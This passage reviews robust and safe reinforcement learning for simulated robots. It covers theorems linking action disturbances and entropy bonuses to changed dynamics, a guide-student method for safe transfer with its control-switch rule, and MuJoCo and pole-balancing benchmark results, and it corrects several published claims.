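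Another approach disturbs the next state instead of the action. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2022 formulation by Kuang and colleagues. The simulator produces a next state, the algorithm searches a small region around it for the state with the lowest value, and the agent learns as if it had landed there.

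This method handles both of the point mass's difficult cases. With time steps of 0.02, adding 50% to the mass changes the next speed by at most 0.0067, and halving the mass changes it by at most 0.02. A region of radius 0.02 contains both changes, and also sideways slips of up to that size if the state records sideways position. But it also contains jumps that no change in physics would cause, and the designer must choose a suitable radius. Chen and colleagues note that the method is equivalent to preparing for changed dynamics when those dynamics are deterministic and within a bounded Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The equivalence may not hold for random dynamics.

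### What the entropy bonus guarantees

The entropy bonus involves no adversary, so its connection to changed physics is less obvious. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove one. They consider episodes of T steps without discounting and an agent that maximises

J(π; p, r) = E[sum over the episode of r(s, a) + entropy of π in s],

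where p stands for the simulator's dynamics. The entropy has a weight of 1.

D(s) measures how far new dynamics p̃ are from p in state s. It is the logarithm of the sum of p/p̃ over all actions and next states. The robust set contains every p̃ for which the total of D(s) over the states the policy visits in a simulator episode is at most ε on average. Because ε limits an average, the dynamics can change a lot in a few states or a little in many.

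The theorem also requires a different reward. To do well on a positive reward r under changed dynamics, the agent has to train on

r̄ = (1/T) log r + entropy of the next state.

The logarithm penalises low rewards heavily, and the second term favours states where the outcome is already random. The proof then has three steps.

1. It writes the return under p̃ as a weighted average over episodes in the simulator. After taking logarithms, the change in dynamics appears as a deduction of log(p/p̃) from the reward at each step.
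2. A standard identity limits the deduction. In any state, its average is at most D minus the combined entropy of the action and the next state.
3. Adding up the steps gives

return under p̃ ≥ T · exp(J(π; p, r̄) − ε).

The bound that Eysenbach and Levine print omits the −ε term and is wrong without it. Suppose there is one state, two actions, one step and a reward of 1 for either action. A policy that picks at random has an entropy of log 2, so the printed bound is 2, but the return is always 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus included, as in their statement of the theorem. The error arises where the proof replaces the limit on the total change with a penalty, which leaves the worst dynamics the same but shifts the value by ε. Restoring the term gives a bound of 1 when ε is log 2, the smallest value for which the set contains the simulator itself.

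The correction doesn't affect the main conclusion that, for a fixed ε, an agent that maximises entropy and r̄ also maximises a lower bound on its return under changed dynamics. But a higher lower bound need not mean a higher return, because the bound rises with randomness even when the return doesn't. In the same example, a policy that always picks the first action also earns 1, but its bound is only 0.5.

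The robust set also leaves out the heavier point mass. D is infinite whenever the new dynamics rule out something that happens in the simulator. Eysenbach and Levine work through a system whose next state has bell-shaped noise. Shifting the next state by β and doubling the noise variance uses up β²/2 plus a constant at each step. If the variance stays the same, they find that D is infinite for any shift. Extra mass shifts the robot's movement without making it noisier, so the theorem does not apply to this change.

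The altered reward also creates a practical difficulty, because engineers normally train on the reward they care about, not on r̄. If every state is equally noisy, training on a reward x in episodes of T steps gives a guarantee about the reward exp(Tx). In an episode of 100 steps, a step with x = 0.6 then counts about 22,000 times as much as a step with x = 0.5. If some states are noisier than others, the designer also has to estimate the entropy of the next state, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be hard.

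Eysenbach and Levine stress that only relatively large entropy weights make a policy robust, whereas large weights kept the agents of Zubia and colleagues from learning at all. Both results can hold because what counts as large depends on the size of the rewards, but the usable range may be narrow. Eysenbach and Levine also say they don't know how their robust set relates to the sets that robust control normally uses, and that entropy may offer no protection against those.

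### When the best policy has to be random

A guarantee against the worst adversary is useful only if training can find a policy that achieves it. The search is easier when it can be limited to deterministic policies, which pick one action per state. Tessler and colleagues show that a deterministic policy can always achieve the best guarantee in the PR-MDP, but that the NR-MDP sometimes requires a stochastic one.

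In the PR-MDP's equation for V(s), each player's action has a term of its own. Whatever the adversary does, the agent's best choice is the action with the highest Q, so it has no reason to conceal its choice by randomising. It also makes no difference which player commits to a policy first. Game theorists call this property strong duality:

max over π of min over π̄ = min over π̄ of max over π.

The NR-MDP blends both players' actions, so each player's best choice depends on the other's. In the earlier example with a reward of u², an agent that commits to a single action first earns less than one that moves second. If random policies are allowed, the order makes no difference.

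The shape of Q determines whether randomness helps. Suppose a robot driving straight at an obstacle can avoid it only by swerving hard left or hard right. An adversary that knows which way the robot will swerve can push it back towards the middle, so the robot gains by being unpredictable. If Q is concave in the executed action, the value of an action midway between two others is at least the average of their values. Replacing a random choice with its average action then never lowers the agent's value, so a deterministic policy is sufficient in the NR-MDP too. Cruising at one ideal speed is closer to this concave case.

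The actor in Action-Robust DDPG outputs a single action, so its policy is deterministic. This is no disadvantage in the PR-MDP. Even in the NR-MDP it has one advantage, because the guarantee for the heavier point mass holds only for deterministic policies.

### What the convergence theorem covers

In each round of the table-based procedure behind the training loop, the adversary moves a fraction η of the way towards its most harmful response. Let v_k be the value after round k and v* the value when both players play optimally. Tessler and colleagues prove for the PR-MDP that

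‖v_k − v*‖ ≤ (1 − η + γη) ‖v_{k−1} − v*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest error in any state. With η = 1, the error shrinks by at least the factor γ in every round. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. With η = 0.1 the same guarantee takes about 4,600 rounds, but Tessler and colleagues expect small steps to be less sensitive to errors.

The proof also shows that the values approach v* from above. Each v_k is the agent's best return against an adversary that may still be improving, so it never falls below v*. A designer who stops training early and relies on v_k will overestimate how well the agent can do in the worst case.

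The theorem assumes a finite number of states, and rewards and dynamics that vary continuously with the action. It also assumes the program solves the agent's problem exactly in every round. Neural networks do not meet this last condition, and Tessler and colleagues say their neural-network version is not guaranteed to converge. They leave open how errors accumulate, and they are concerned that a small change in the adversary may dramatically change the agent's best response.

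They expect a similar result for the NR-MDP if each adversary update solves a small game in every state, with random policies allowed. This is harder than the PR-MDP update, in which the adversary only has to find the action with the lowest Q-value.

### How much data robust learning needs

The convergence theorem says nothing about how many episodes an agent needs when it has to learn the dynamics by trial and error. Liu and colleagues answer this for PR-MDPs with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. With high probability, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes on the order of

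S A H³ / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that ε is at most H/S. Here ε is an error in the return, not the limit on changed dynamics in the entropy theorem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case α = 0. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes in the hardest problems, so no algorithm that works for every α can do fundamentally better. Preparing for the adversary adds at most logarithmic factors to this bound, although the robust policy may collect less reward when nothing disturbs its actions.

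The algorithm is this efficient because it exploits the structure of the PR-MDP. Liu and colleagues compare it with two methods for general two-player games. One needs A times as many episodes, and the other needs H² times as many, or 10,000 times as many when each episode has 100 steps.

They also bound the regret, which is how far the worst-case return of the policy in use falls short of the best possible worst-case return, summed over all K training episodes. For large K, the bound grows in proportion to √(SAH³K), so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Regret measures the quality of the successive policies under attack and doesn't count accidents during training.

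These are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict how many episodes an ordinary problem needs. The cliff-walking grid has 48 cells and four moves. With episodes of at most 100 steps and an allowed error of 1, the formula gives 192 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the allowed error would quadruple that number. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the bound gives no finite number for it.

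During training, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps an upper estimate of the best possible worst-case value and a lower estimate of its current policy's worst-case value. The gap between them certifies that, with high probability, the policy's worst-case value is within that distance of the best possible. This certificate applies to the environment in which the agent trained, with an adversary taking over at the chosen rate. If the target robot's dynamics lie outside the PR-MDP's uncertainty set, as those of a consistently heavier robot do, even a gap of zero does not guarantee any level of performance on that robot.

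## A theorem and a method for safe transfer

None of these guarantees shows that an agent will stay within its cost budget in the target environment. Zubia and colleagues address that problem with a theorem and a training method. Both extend earlier work that assumed the physics would stay the same.

### A guide and a student

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between two agents, a guide and a student. The guide learns to move around safely in the source environment, which has costs but no task reward. The student then learns the task in the target environment. The guide takes over when the student gets into an unsafe situation, and the student receives extra reward for acting like the guide. Because the guide is trained without the task, one guide can help students with many tasks.

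The student needs information that the guide never had. In the experiments, the student's sensors also detect the goal, which doesn't exist in the source environment. A function σ therefore maps each target state s to a source state, here by deleting the goal readings. When the guide acts in the target environment, it receives σ(s) instead of s.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source environment is also safe in the target environment, under three conditions:

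- Both environments have the same actions.
- The source budget is no larger than the target budget.
- σ deletes nothing that affects safety. If it translates two target states into the same source state, then any given action has the same expected cost Q_c in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

The proof is one line:

guide's cost in target = guide's cost in source ≤ source budget ≤ target budget.

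The equality at the start depends on the definition of the source environment. Each source state stands for a group of target states, and its dynamics and costs are weighted averages over that group. The proof uses an agent that spends its first T steps in the source environment and the rest in the target environment, and shows that adding one more source step never changes the expected cost.

An invented example shows why the third condition matters. Suppose σ deletes the sensor reading that distinguishes wet floors from dry ones, and driving on has an expected cost of 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.5 on a wet one. If the two floors are weighted equally in the source environment, the expected cost there is 0.3. With a budget of 0.4, driving on is safe in the source environment but exceeds the budget whenever the floor is wet. The third condition excludes this σ because the two floors have different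 expected costs.

Taken literally, the condition also excludes the σ used in the experiments. Suppose two states differ only in the position of the goal, which is behind a hazard in one and in the open in the other. A policy that drives straight to the goal incurs a cost only in the first, so the expected costs differ. Requiring equal costs only under policies that ignore the deleted readings is enough to fix this, because the proof uses the condition only for the guide's policy, which does not observe the goal.

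The assumption that physics stays the same is harder to remove. It follows from building the source environment out of the target environment, although it is not one of the three conditions. If the real robot is 10% heavier than the simulated one, the simulator is no longer an average of the real environment and the equality fails. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the source environment may give no useful safety information if the costs or the robot's trajectories change.

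### The theorem for unknown dynamics

Zubia and colleagues replace the target's single dynamics with an uncertainty set U. The guide is trained without access to U but must then be safe under all the dynamics in U. Their theorem has four premises.

1. The two environments share the same actions. A guide trained on throttle and steering could not otherwise control the target robot.
2. A mapping σ from target states to source states preserves expected cost, as in Yang and colleagues' third condition. The proof needs this to hold for every dynamics in U. The mapping must also preserve boundedness, meaning that it turns a bounded set of dynamics into another bounded set.
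3. U is bounded. There is a number ε such that no two members are further apart than ε.
4. The source budget is no larger than the target budget.

An earlier version of the work, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024), required σ to be continuous and bounded instead. The theorem is the same in both versions.

For each P in U, the mapping gives a translated version P† that works on source states. If t and t′ are source states, then

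P†(t′ | t, a) = sum of ω(s) P(s′ | s, a) over all s with σ(s) = t and all s′ with σ(s′) = t′,

where the weights ω(s) add up to 1 for each t. This is the averaging that Yang and colleagues used to build their source environment. Here the source environment exists independently, with its own nominal dynamics P₀, and P† may be quite different from P₀.

The theorem guarantees a robustness radius δ such that if a policy is safe in the source environment under every dynamics within δ of P₀, then the same policy, applied through σ, is safe in the target environment under every dynamics in U. The proof has four steps.

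1. Let δ be the largest distance between P₀ and any translated P†. It is finite because U is bounded and the translation preserves boundedness. (If no distance is the largest, their least upper bound works as well.)
2. Take any P in U. Its translation P† lies within δ of P₀, so by hypothesis the policy's expected cost under P† is within the source budget.
3. The policy has the same expected cost in the target environment under P as it has under P†, because σ preserves expected cost.
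4. The source budget is no larger than the target budget, so the policy is safe in the target environment.

The theorem also requires both environments to assign the same costs, a fifth premise that neither version states. Step 2 uses the costs of the source environment, while step 3 uses those of the target. If the source environment contains no hazards, every policy has a cost of zero there under any dynamics, and all four stated premises can hold. Yet most of these policies could be unsafe in a target environment full of hazards. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem because they derive the source costs from the target costs. Zubia and colleagues avoid it in their experiments because their source and target environments differ mainly in the goal and the physics.

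### How demanding the theorem's hypothesis is

Zubia and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which is mostly true of those about the two environments but not of the theorem's assumption that the guide is already safe under every dynamics within δ of the simulator. The proof picks δ large enough to include everything the target environment might do. A designer can therefore use the theorem to decide what kind of guide to look for, but it does not show that such a guide exists or that action disturbances will produce one.

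The theorem also does not show that δ is small. The bound ε limits how far the members of U lie from each other, while δ also depends on how far they lie from the simulator. If engineers know that the real robot weighs exactly twice as much as the simulated one, U has a single member, so ε is zero, but δ is not.

Being safe everywhere within δ can also be much harder than being safe everywhere in U. In the point-mass example from the previous section, if distance is the change in the next speed, δ must be at least 0.02 to cover a robot with half the mass. A wind as strong as the robot's motor changes the next speed by the same amount, so the guide would also have to stay safe in that wind, even if the target environment has no wind.

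The result depends heavily on the distance measure, which neither version of the paper defines. Total variation is a natural choice for probabilities, but it never exceeds 1. Every uncertainty set is then bounded with ε = 1, so the third premise excludes none of them.

Total variation also makes the theorem useless for most changes in physics. If the simulator is deterministic, making the robot even slightly heavier gives dynamics at distance 1 from the simulator's, so δ has to be 1. That radius includes every possible dynamics, even one that holds the robot inside a hazard whatever it does. At a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost over a long episode would be about 100. Zubia and colleagues use budgets of 5, 8 and 25, so no policy could satisfy the theorem's hypothesis. A measure based on how far the next state moves avoids this problem, though it still includes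 the wind.

Zubia and colleagues concede that a safe policy may not exist, and they also point out that a safe guide can be useless. In many environments, doing nothing is safe under all the dynamics in U, but a student learns nothing from a guide that never moves. They suggest that a guide that explores more and takes some risks may lower the total cost, because the student learns faster. The theorem doesn't account for this, so they judge guides by separate measures of the student's performance.

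Even a guide that satisfies the theorem is safe only in expectation, so it can still far exceed the budget in single episodes.

### The missing link between α and δ

The theorem is about changed dynamics and does not mention action disturbances. To apply it, a designer would need to know which δ a policy is robust to when it is trained with a given disturbance strength α. In the 2025 version, Zubia and colleagues write that two earlier papers proved that α makes a policy robust to some δ. Neither paper contains this result for random noise or for an adversary. The 2024 version does not include this claim about earlier work.

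*Provably Efficient Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Using Unsupervised Learning* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2020) studies a different problem, in which agents receive complicated observations, such as images, generated by a small number of hidden states. Its algorithm groups observations that seem to come from the same hidden state, then learns as if the groups were the states. The paper proves that the number of episodes the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of hidden states, however many different observations there are. It proves nothing about disturbed actions or changed dynamics. Its experiments also use the symbol α, but for how random the test environment is.

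The other paper is closer, because it contains the entropy theorem from the previous section. Eysenbach and Levine also show that the permitted change in dynamics is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode, and they conclude that a larger entropy weight enlarges the set of dynamics covered. This resembles the link that Zubia and colleagues need, but it applies only to the entropy bonus. It also guarantees reward, not safety, since an agent can earn a high return while exceeding its cost budget. The result about the set's size assumes discrete actions, whereas the robot of Zubia and colleagues has continuous throttle and steering.

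The nearest result for adversaries is a theorem by Tessler and colleagues that solving a PR-MDP with a given α is equivalent to preparing for a specific set of dynamics. The theorem doesn't apply to the NR-MDP in which Zubia and colleagues train. Even for a PR-MDP, it would not directly provide a δ. Any positive radius in total variation includes some dynamics that occasionally carry the robot straight into a distant hazard. No replaced action can do that, so the PR-MDP's set excludes these dynamics at any α below 1.

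A weak link does exist for any policy whose cost is below its budget. If each step costs at most 1 and the dynamics change by at most δ in total variation in every state, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

γδ / (1 − γ)².

A policy whose cost is below its budget by a margin m is therefore safe for any δ up to m(1 − γ)²/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5, a guide that never incurs cost in the simulator has a margin of 5, so δ can be at most about 0.0005. The dynamics could then differ from the simulator's in roughly one step out of 2,000, which is far too little to cover a heavier robot. The formula does not include α. Training with a larger α may widen the margin, but by how much depends on the task.

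Zubia and colleagues have no general formula, so they run experiments with different values of α. Their claim that a larger α makes the guide safe in more target environments is a hypothesis that these experiments test.

### Training a guide that moves

The method begins in the source environment, where a bonus for movement keeps the guide from standing still. Zubia and colleagues take this distance bonus from Yang and colleagues:

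bonus(s, a) = E[‖f(s) − f(s′)‖],

where s′ is the next state and f picks out the features that count as movement. In the 2024 version, Zubia and colleagues give the example of an agent that observes both its position and its orientation. If f keeps only the position, the agent earns nothing by turning on the spot.

The bonus rewards speed more directly than exploration, because a robot that drives back and forth can earn as much as one that crosses the whole arena. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus doesn't explicitly promote exploration, but they found that it worked in practice. They compared a guide trained with the bonus to one that maximised only its entropy. Both guides were safe, but the one without the bonus stayed in a small area, and its student needed more interactions with the target environment to find a good policy.

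Zubia and colleagues add the action disturbances or the entropy bonus to this training, the only stage that uses either to prepare the agent for changed dynamics.

### When the guide takes over

The theorem covers a guide that controls the robot throughout. In the target environment, however, each episode starts with the student in control, and at first the student is untrained. Yang and colleagues let the student act until the first cost occurs, then give the guide control for the rest of the episode. They call this rule control-switch.

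The two papers by Zubia and colleagues give different formulas for the rule. In the 2024 paper, the guide acts only if the current cost is above zero, so the student regains control as soon as the robot leaves the hazard. In the 2025 paper, the guide acts if any cost has occurred so far in the episode, as in Yang and colleagues' rule. The text of both papers describes the student as acting whenever the cost signal is zero, which fits only the 2024 formula.

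The difference could be large. Suppose an untrained student drives into a hazard after every 20 steps in control, and the guide needs three steps to get out. Under the 2024 formula, the student enters a hazard about 43 times in a 1,000-step episode, for a total cost of about 130. Under the 2025 formula, it enters a hazard once, for a cost of 3, plus any cost the guide incurs later. Both versions use the name control-switch and report the same results tables, so the experiments probably followed the later formula.

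With that formula, a short calculation extends the theorem from the guide to the pair. Suppose the guide meets the budget d from every state in which it might take over. The student's first cost is at most 1, and the guide then adds an expected discounted cost of at most γd, so the total is at most

1 + γd.

With d = 5 and γ = 0.99 this is 5.95, slightly over budget. If the designer trains the guide to a budget of 4 instead, the total is at most 4.96, and even an untrained student stays within the target budget of 5 on average.

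The calculation depends on the guide staying within its budget from every state. Zubia and colleagues define a safe policy as one that does this, but a guide trained with neural networks is not guaranteed to do so. Yang and colleagues train their guide on the states in its memory and expect it to stay within budget even if it starts from an unsafe state. But a clumsy student can bring the robot into states that the guide has rarely or never encountered, such as heading at full speed into a group of hazards.

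A guide's safety can depend heavily on the state it starts in. A guide that does nothing is safe if it starts in the open, but if it takes over inside a hazard with a cost of 1 per step, it stays there and the expected discounted cost approaches 100. The guide therefore has to be good at getting out of unsafe states, and a low average cost in its own episodes doesn't prove that it is.

Zubia and colleagues found a version of this problem in students that always choose the same action in a given state. These students were much more likely to end up in states from which the guide could not recover. To reduce the problem, the researchers added random noise with a strength of 0.75 to the students' actions. This noise is meant to stop the students from repeating themselves and is unrelated to the disturbances used to train the guide.

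The guide takes over only after a cost has occurred, so the rule also cannot prevent the first accident. This is acceptable for a small robot that drives briefly through a forbidden zone, but not for a robot at the top of a staircase, where the first cost might be a fall.

Yang and colleagues tested the switching rule in simulated navigation tasks with unchanged physics, repeating each experiment ten times. When only the student collected data, it broke the safety constraint early in training. When only the guide collected data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe, high-performing policy because its training data never included the results of its own actions. Reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule did not keep training safe in the two harder tasks.

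### Learning from the guide

The guide collects some of the data that the student learns from, which can destabilise training because the two agents behave differently. Yang and colleagues therefore weight each recorded step by the probability that the student would have chosen the action, divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. They limit the weight to between 0.1 and 2. This gives little influence over the student's updates to actions that the guide often takes but the student would almost never take. They also store the two agents' data separately and draw three quarters of each training sample from the student's data.

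The student also has a direct incentive to imitate the guide. If π_g is the guide's policy, the student's reward for the task, r, becomes

r + λ log π_g(a | σ(s)),

where λ is the price on cost from constrained training. Yang and colleagues derive this from a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the student's choice of actions differs from the guide's. The rest of the penalty becomes a bonus for the student's entropy. Zubia and colleagues use the same measure of similarity when both policies are random. If either always picks one action, they compare that action with the average action of the other.

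Suppose, as an invented example, that moves are discrete and λ is 2. A move that the guide makes half the time reduces the student's reward by 1.4, while one it makes 1% of the time reduces it by 9.2. Early in training the student is usually unsafe, so λ rises and imitation matters a lot. Once the student's cost falls below the budget, λ falls towards zero and the student can concentrate on its task. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed λ and one that declined on a schedule. Neither made training less safe, but with both, the students took longer to reach a good policy.

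As λ falls, the guide's robustness has less effect on what the student learns. The finished student is an ordinary constrained agent trained in the target environment, and the theorem does not cover it. Learning under the real dynamics is an advantage, but the student may again use its whole budget, which leaves no margin if the robot later wears out or the floor changes.

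## Simulation tests of performance under changed physics

No formula predicts how much change in physics a policy will tolerate after training at a given α, so researchers measure it. Most train policies in a simulator with its standard masses and friction, some with disturbances to the agent and some without. They then switch the disturbances off, change a mass or a friction coefficient, and record each policy's average return over many episodes. Repeating the test over a range of values gives a curve for each training method, or a grid if two properties change at once.

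The height of a curve matters as well as its flatness. A policy that earns 600 at every mass has a flat curve but is worse than one whose return falls from 1,000 to 700 over the same range. These tests also measure only reward, not safety cost.

### An adversary that pushes the body

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a push against the robot's feet. The paper's method, RARL, trains an adversary to push the robot at fixed points on its body. The agent learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen agent, and the cycle repeats. These pushes don't pass through the robot's motors, so they are not action disturbances, but later tests of action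 disturbances follow a similar design.

The experiments used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. One was to balance a pole on a cart. The others were to move forward with the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and Swimmer, a chain of three links in a thick fluid. Pinto and colleagues compared their method with TRPO, a standard training algorithm, without an adversary. They trained 50 policies per task with each method because results in reinforcement learning vary a lot with the random starting point.

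When Pinto and colleagues changed the mass of the torso or the pole, the RARL policies kept more of their return than the ordinary policies did. Changing the friction sharply reduced the return of the ordinary policies and affected the RARL policies less. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL also did better for most combinations of changed mass and friction. The researchers left Swimmer out of these tests because mass and friction hardly affect how well it swims.

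The adversary found some attacks that a designer might not think of. For example, when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to stay under the pole, which could take it off the end of its track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have responded by slowing down. But the study did not compare the adversary with random pushes, so it does not show that the adversary needs to learn.

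### Action disturbances and changed masses

Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary control over the agent's actions. In their tuning runs on Hopper, the PR-MDP worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP often did about as well, but its performance showed no clear relation to α or the other settings.

The PR-MDP gave more dependable results than the NR-MDP on Hopper with changed masses, although the mathematics would suggest the opposite. For a point mass, an NR-MDP adversary can reproduce extra weight exactly, while the PR-MDP's uncertainty set excludes every robot that is consistently heavier. How reliably a neural network can learn in each process seems to have mattered more than which dynamics the process covers.

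Tessler and colleagues then kept the settings fixed and trained policies for other MuJoCo robots. They tested these policies with changed masses and with random actions replacing the chosen ones at varying rates. Both kinds of training beat ordinary DDPG in most tasks, but neither was best in every task.

The results on the other robots are stronger evidence than those on Hopper, because Tessler and colleagues used the Hopper results to choose the settings. With five training runs per setting, some settings will look good by luck. If 20 settings were equally good, the best five-run average among them would be expected to exceed the true value by about 0.8 standard deviations of a single run. This could inflate the Hopper results, but not the results on robots they didn't use to make that choice.

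### The failure at pole-balancing

Training with action disturbances did worst on the simplest of these tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. PR-MDP training failed on this task in the tests by Tessler and colleagues. Lee and Lee later compared seven methods on their own version of it, with 20 training runs for each. They measured performance with a penalty that grows with the pole's tilt, the cart's distance from the centre and the motor's effort, and that has no safety budget. The table gives the average penalty for each method, and lower is better.

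| Training method | No disturbance | Constant push of 6 on the pole | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| PR-MDP, α = 0.1 | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| NR-MDP, α = 0.1 | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

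Agents trained with either kind of action disturbance did worse than ordinary DDPG in every column. On the undisturbed pole, the PR-MDP policies had seven times the cost of DDPG, and the NR-MDP policies had 13 times. The disturbances therefore made the agents less accurate in the source environment without making them more tolerant of changed masses or pushes.

Lee and Lee used the same α of 0.1 as Tessler and colleagues, so their result confirms the failure but does not show whether the adversary was too strong for this task. Testing several smaller values of α on the pole would help answer that question.

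The mathematics suggests a reason for the poor results on changed masses in particular. For most methods, the hardest test was a pole with a quarter of its standard mass. The joints in this simulator have damping, a form of friction, which slows a light pole more than a heavy one. A lighter pole therefore tips differently even if the cart moves in the same way. This makes the change unmatched, so training with action disturbances does not guarantee robustness to it.

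### Why undisturbed performance sometimes rises

Pinto et al. and Tessler et al. both report that agents trained with an adversary often do better than ordinarily trained agents even when nothing disturbs them and the physics stay the same. Ordinary training is meant to maximize undisturbed return, so no other method could beat it if it found the best policy. A gain therefore means that ordinary training didn't find the best policy and that the adversary somehow helped the agent learn.

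Action disturbances could help by making the agent explore. On Hopper, PR-MDP training beat DDPG even without exploration noise, and Tessler and colleagues conclude that the adversary's takeovers provided enough variety by themselves.

Most of the gains from the NR-MDP came from planning for disturbances rather than experiencing them, so exploration can't explain those gains. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this planning acts as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. A critic that accounts for small errors in every future action will give a low value to a plan that works only if each action is exact. Such plans may be artefacts of the critic's errors, so avoiding them could also help the agent when its actions aren't disturbed.

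An adversary may also reduce the number of training runs that go badly. On Hopper, the 50 RARL policies had a higher average return than the 50 ordinary ones, and their returns varied much less. But the best RARL policy scored 3,590 and the best ordinary one 3,614, so the adversary would not have helped a designer who could train 50 policies and keep the best one for this task.

The gains are also inconsistent between studies. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) retrained RARL with the same underlying algorithm, TRPO. The table compares returns without disturbances in the two studies. The first two columns show the return of each method's best policy, and the last two show average returns over ten training runs on a normalised scale.

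| Robot | Pinto and colleagues: TRPO | RARL | Dong and colleagues: TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

RARL raised the return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d in the earlier study and slightly lowered it in the later one, by Dong and colleagues. They write that their results agree with the earlier finding, but this is true mainly of their own method, which uses several adversaries. The Walker2d results also varied by more than 0.4 between runs, far more than they differed between methods.

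### Training against a group of adversaries

Tessler and colleagues found that strengthening the adversary with extra updates does not reliably produce a more robust agent. They suspect that an adversary that converges quickly may lead the agent to converge to a poor policy.

Dong and colleagues identify two weaknesses in training against a single adversary. The adversary may settle on a mediocre attack, so the agent never trains against the worst case. Or it may find an attack too extreme to occur in practice, and preparing for that attack makes the agent perform worse under ordinary conditions.

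Their method trains the agent against a group of ten adversaries, which push the robot's body as in RARL. Each round, it estimates the agent's return against all ten and improves only the three that reduce the return most. It then estimates the returns again and trains the agent on its average return against the worst three. The larger group makes it more likely that at least one adversary is dangerous, and averaging over three keeps a single unusual attack from dominating the agent's training.

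A short calculation shows why numbers might help. Suppose a randomly drawn adversary has a probability p of doing almost as much harm as the worst possible one. A group of m adversaries then contains at least one of these with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If p is 0.1, ten adversaries are enough in 65% of cases, and 29 are enough in 95%. Dong and colleagues prove a theorem of this form, but nobody knows p for a real robot, and it could be tiny. The theorem also assumes fixed adversaries, but the method trains them. Another theorem in the paper is meant to show that the number of distinct adversaries needed for an error of ε is on the order of 1/ε, but it proves only a lower bound.

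Dong and colleagues tested each finished policy with random noise on its actions and against a new adversary trained specifically to defeat it. They also included RAP, an earlier method that trains against a population of adversaries and weights them equally.

| Robot and test | No adversary | RARL | RAP | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, action noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
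| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, action noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, action noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The group helped most against new adversaries, where it roughly doubled the return of the next best method on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. This test favours the group because the attacks resemble those in training. With random action noise, the group only matched RARL on HalfCheetah and was barely ahead on Walker2d. Under changed mass and friction, Dong and colleagues claim significant gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but not on Walker2d.

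Concentrating on the worst three adversaries was important. In a Hopper variant that improved all ten adversaries in every round, the return against a new adversary dropped from 0.84 to 0.63. These agents did badly even against an adversary they had trained against.

The choice of training algorithm can matter as much as the number of adversaries. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiments with PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO, RARL's return on Hopper against a new adversary rose from 0.54 to 0.88, slightly above the 0.87 from training with a group of adversaries. RARL was also ahead under action noise, 0.94 to 0.88. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, training with a group still gave much better results against new adversaries.

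### Limiting the adversary's force

Lee and Lee keep one adversary but train it on the ratio of task cost to squared force, which discourages it from pushing as hard as it can. This method was mediocre on the single pole but did much better on a harder task with two poles hinged end to end. In that task, an episode ends with a penalty if the tip falls below one metre.

With no disturbance, the ratio method had an average cost of 0.08 on the double pole, about a thirtieth of ordinary DDPG's. Under a constant push of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the best of the other methods. The poles fell in 8% of its episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the five other methods in the main comparison. A push of 6, stronger than any the adversary could apply in training, nearly removed the advantage. The ratio method's cost rose to 7.29 and RARL's to 8.01, and the poles fell in 78%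 of the ratio method's episodes.

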